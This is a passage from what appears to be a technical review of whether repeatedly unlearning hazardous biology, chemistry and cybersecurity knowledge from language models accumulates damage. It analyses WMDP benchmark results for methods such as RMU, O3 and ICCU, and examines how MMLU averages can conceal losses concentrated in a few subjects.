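A developer who keeps the original weights and the texts used for each removal can restart from those weights whenever a hazard is added to the list, and run joint unlearning on the texts for every hazard so far. The released model has then been through only one removal, however many times the list has grown. Repeated removals could not have damaged it, so a single-run evaluation of the current list would be the right test.

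This reply is much stronger for hazardous knowledge than for privacy. A person who asks for deletion may object to the company keeping a copy of the data, but a developer can keep biology papers and public code. Developers may also want to keep the original model. Li and colleagues propose giving everyday users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the unrestricted one.

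Starting again for each request is also unlikely to require a prohibitive amount of computation. If every hazard has a corpus of the same size, starting again for each of ten requests means processing $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ corpora, compared with 10 for successive removals. But Pal and colleagues found that 30 biology articles worked about as well as 600, and RMU updates only three layers. Turani and colleagues' method already starts again for each new request, recomputing its steering directions from all the forget data so far. This took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor in their tests.

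The reply fails for anyone without the original weights. A company that downloads a model after its developer has removed some knowledge can only remove more from the altered version. The same is true of a developer who has deleted the original because a stolen copy would be dangerous or because a regulator required it.

Further training makes it harder to restart from the original model. Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge in January, trains the model on new material from February to June, and has to remove a second hazard in July. Going back to January's original would lose five months of training. The developer can avoid this by continuing to train the original model and making an unlearned copy for each release. This does not work if the later training was done only on the unlearned copy, as when a customer fine-tunes the public version and does not share the data.

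Gao and colleagues raise a different obstacle, that a model's original training data may become unavailable because of expired licences or privacy and copyright rules. This would hamper methods that draw their retain set from the training data. It is a weak objection to RMU, which did well with Wikipedia text as its retain set.

Finally, starting again avoids the damage from repeated unlearning but not the damage from removing more material. Removing ten subjects may reduce general ability much more than removing two, even in one run, and an evaluation on two subjects would not detect this. A larger single-run test would reveal this scalability problem, though.

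Removal will be repeated, but the argument also depends on each removal starting from the model left by the last. That is true for downstream developers and for those who have lost or abandoned the original model. The company that trained the model can instead start each removal from the original.

### Biology and then chemistry

When removals build on one another, evidence from other benchmarks suggests, on balance, that the repetition itself does harm. In the best-matched comparison, on TOFU, five successive requests did more damage than one joint run, though Jang and colleagues found the reverse when each run stopped at a threshold. Only two papers address this question directly for WMDP.

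Gao and colleagues, who developed O3, removed biology knowledge and then chemistry knowledge from Llama-2-7B. They split the WMDP questions into 70% for unlearning, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They compared O3 with preference optimization and SOPO, which, unlike O3, had a retain set.

| Method | Questions used for unlearning, after biology | Test questions | Retained questions | Questions used for unlearning, after chemistry | Test questions | Retained questions |
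|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | 45.3 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 55.9 |
| SOPO | 30.0 | 26.4 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 57.2 |
| O3 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 55.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 57.2 |

Accuracy on retained questions rose between the two removals for every method, by 0.9, 4.7 and 1.9 points. A second removal is unlikely to have improved the models, so changes of a few points in this table probably reflect noise or a different mix of questions.

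O3 has the lowest accuracy on the chemistry test questions, 12.8%, but a model that had never learned the subject would score about 25% by guessing. The low score therefore doesn't show that O3 forgets best. The test also has only about 82 questions (20% of 408), which gives a standard error of roughly four points.

The test used only two removals, the shortest possible sequence. The table has no scores from before the biology removal, so it does not show how much damage that removal did, and no run removed both sets at once for comparison. Li and colleagues deliberately kept WMDP questions out of the forget set, but Gao and colleagues trained on them, so their removal may have been narrower. The result is mild evidence that damage does not accumulate rapidly, but the test could not have detected slow accumulation.

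### Biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn

*ICCU* has the longer test, removing biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry. It applies five older methods to each subject in turn and scores the models after the last removal. LUNAR redirects the activations on forget-set text towards those associated with being unable to answer. The ICCU row shows the version in which a filter decides whether to refuse before the model answers.

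| Method | Qwen3-14B: biology | Cyber | Chemistry | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: biology | Cyber | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 29.9 | 30.2 |
| NPO | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
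| LUNAR | 44.8 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 61.2 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| O3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 61.9 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.2 | 49.8 |
| ICCU | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 73.1 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 60.6 |

RMU's MMLU losses are surprisingly large compared with the earlier results. Llama-3-8B loses 34 points and ends barely above guessing, so its low WMDP scores don't show that hazardous knowledge was removed selectively. Qwen3-14B loses 15 points and still answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, a single RMU run on biology lowered Zephyr-7B's score by one point.

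The table does not establish that the two additional removals caused the difference, because it gives scores only after the third removal. It includes no joint run over the three subjects and no run that removes each subject from a fresh copy. The models also differ from Zephyr-7B, and RMU needs tuning for each model. A single badly tuned run on Llama-3-8B could have produced the same collapse. The experimenters were testing a method of their own, so they had less reason to tune the others carefully. The sequence also includes chemistry, which Li and colleagues left in place for fear of damaging the model.

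O3 lowers MMLU scores by 13 points on Qwen3-14B and 11 on Llama-3-8B, but Gao and colleagues found no decline on retained questions after two removals. O3 leaves the original weights frozen, so the drop presumably comes from its detectors reacting to ordinary questions.

*ICCU* compares single and combined removals for its own method, which stores refusal rules instead of changing weights. On Llama-3-8B, the filter wrongly refused 1.9% of MMLU questions with the biology rules alone, 3.0% with the cybersecurity rules alone and 1.3% with the chemistry rules alone. With all three sets active it wrongly refused 3.1%, compared with the 6.2% expected if each set had blocked different questions, so the wrong refusals mostly overlapped. The filter refused 97.3% of biology questions with the biology rules alone and 96.8% with all three sets. Three removals thus caused few more wrong refusals than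 the cybersecurity removal alone, but this result may not hold for methods that alter the model.

### What successive runs of RMU could do

The RMU loss suggests where accumulated damage might come from. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU pushes activations toward a fixed target, $c\,u$, where its forget term reaches zero. If a later removal covers a text whose activations an earlier one has already scrambled, and uses the same random direction, the forget term starts near zero and the model hardly changes. If the developer draws a new direction, the term is large again and the activations move to a new place, though no further from the origin.

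CUT would behave worse. Its destination is the reference model's own activation plus a push $c\,v$, where $v$ is the direction from expert to novice. Suppose the developer takes the latest model as the reference for each new removal. A text that appears in every forget set then moves by $c\,v$ each time, and after $T$ removals that reach their targets its activations have shifted by

$$h_T(x) - h_0(x) = T\,c\,v$$

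With the original model as the reference, the shift stays at $c\,v$.

The choice of reference model also matters for the retain term. Suppose each removal may move the activations on ordinary text by up to $d$ from the reference. If each removal uses the previous model as its reference, the activations can drift by as much as $T\,d$ over $T$ removals. Using the original model as the reference for every removal keeps the limit at $d$, at least on the text in the retain set. A developer who still has the original weights can therefore limit the drift without starting each removal from scratch. These are deductions from the losses, and nobody has yet published an experiment on WMDP that varies the reference.

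Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that related requests do more harm than unrelated ones, because the later request over-unlearns what the earlier one has weakened. A developer who finds a gap in a biology removal would run another removal on biology. Both WMDP sequences move to a new subject each time, so they don't test the case where repetition is most likely to do harm.

### Longer sequences with other kinds of harmful text

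PCH runs to 300 requests and has a category of harmful content, but it does not supply the missing evidence on hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues limit that category to texts such as rumours and exclude genuinely unsafe material. The models also learned these texts by fine-tuning shortly before the test, whereas hazardous biology comes from the original training and is closely connected to the rest of what a model knows about biology. PCH also mixes its three categories at random, so only about 100 of the 300 deletions concern harmful text, and its main scores combine all three categories.

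Gao and colleagues ran two further sequences that are each closer to hazardous-knowledge removal in some respect. In one, they split 200 examples of harmful answers into three requests and removed them from Llama-2-7B. With the O3 method, the model's toxicity score on a standard set of prompts fell from 0.057 after the first request to 0.050 after the third, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA did not fall. This sequence tests the model's behaviour more than its knowledge.

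In the other, they removed whole school subjects, first biology and physics, then chemistry and economics. Between the two removals, SOPO lost 1.1 points on a test of common sense and 2.8 on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions. O3 lost nothing on either. The larger loss on science is consistent with removal mainly harming neighbouring knowledge, but it is small, and again there were only two steps.

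Xu and colleagues cite several works, including *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and Prabhu, 2025), for the claim that applying single-run methods to each request in turn often severely degrades utility. They also cite it for the danger that an attacker could flood the system with requests, which hardly applies to hazardous knowledge because the developer chooses what to remove. For hazardous knowledge, the claim that repeated deletion does more harm than a large forget set therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of data. The analogy is reasonable, but the two direct tests neither confirm nor refute it.

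### What an MMLU average can hide

A test run after a single removal cannot measure damage from later ones. A further claim is that the usual score, MMLU accuracy, would miss this damage even if evaluators retested the model after every removal, because it averages over 57 subjects and hazardous knowledge is closely related to only a few of them.

Li and colleagues found that CUT sharply lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy in virology and computer security but preserved it in college biology and college computer science. They concluded that the method removes too much, and attributed this to the Wikipedia retain set, which does not specify exactly which biology to keep. If MMLU's 57 subjects are weighted equally, the model's 1.5-point loss could come entirely from two subjects losing about 43 points each.

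Suppose that five successive removals each eliminated most of the model's competence in two more subjects. Its MMLU score would fall by about 7.5 points, from 58.5 to 51.0. An evaluator who saw only the overall score might accept the drop as a modest general decline, even though the loss was concentrated in ten subjects.

Wrongful refusals have the same problem. ICCU wrongly refuses 3.1% of MMLU questions, or about 430, and an average subject has about 250. The refusals could be spread thinly across all subjects, or they could cover most of the questions in virology and computer security. These two cases would affect a medical student very differently, but the published average does not distinguish them.

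However, Li and colleagues found the loss in virology in a single run, because they reported scores by subject. The average concealed the loss, so an evaluator can detect this kind of damage by reporting each subject's score, without running a sequence of removals. Detecting accumulation would require subject scores after each removal, and neither of the WMDP sequences includes them.

Unlearning may cause harm that MMLU does not measure. PCH includes a model that still scored 68% on MMLU but could no longer solve any school mathematics problems in writing. Barez and colleagues describe tensions between unlearning and other safety mechanisms, and list preserving safety features as an open problem. If unlearning made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, that change would not affect its WMDP or MMLU scores, because neither benchmark tests refusal.
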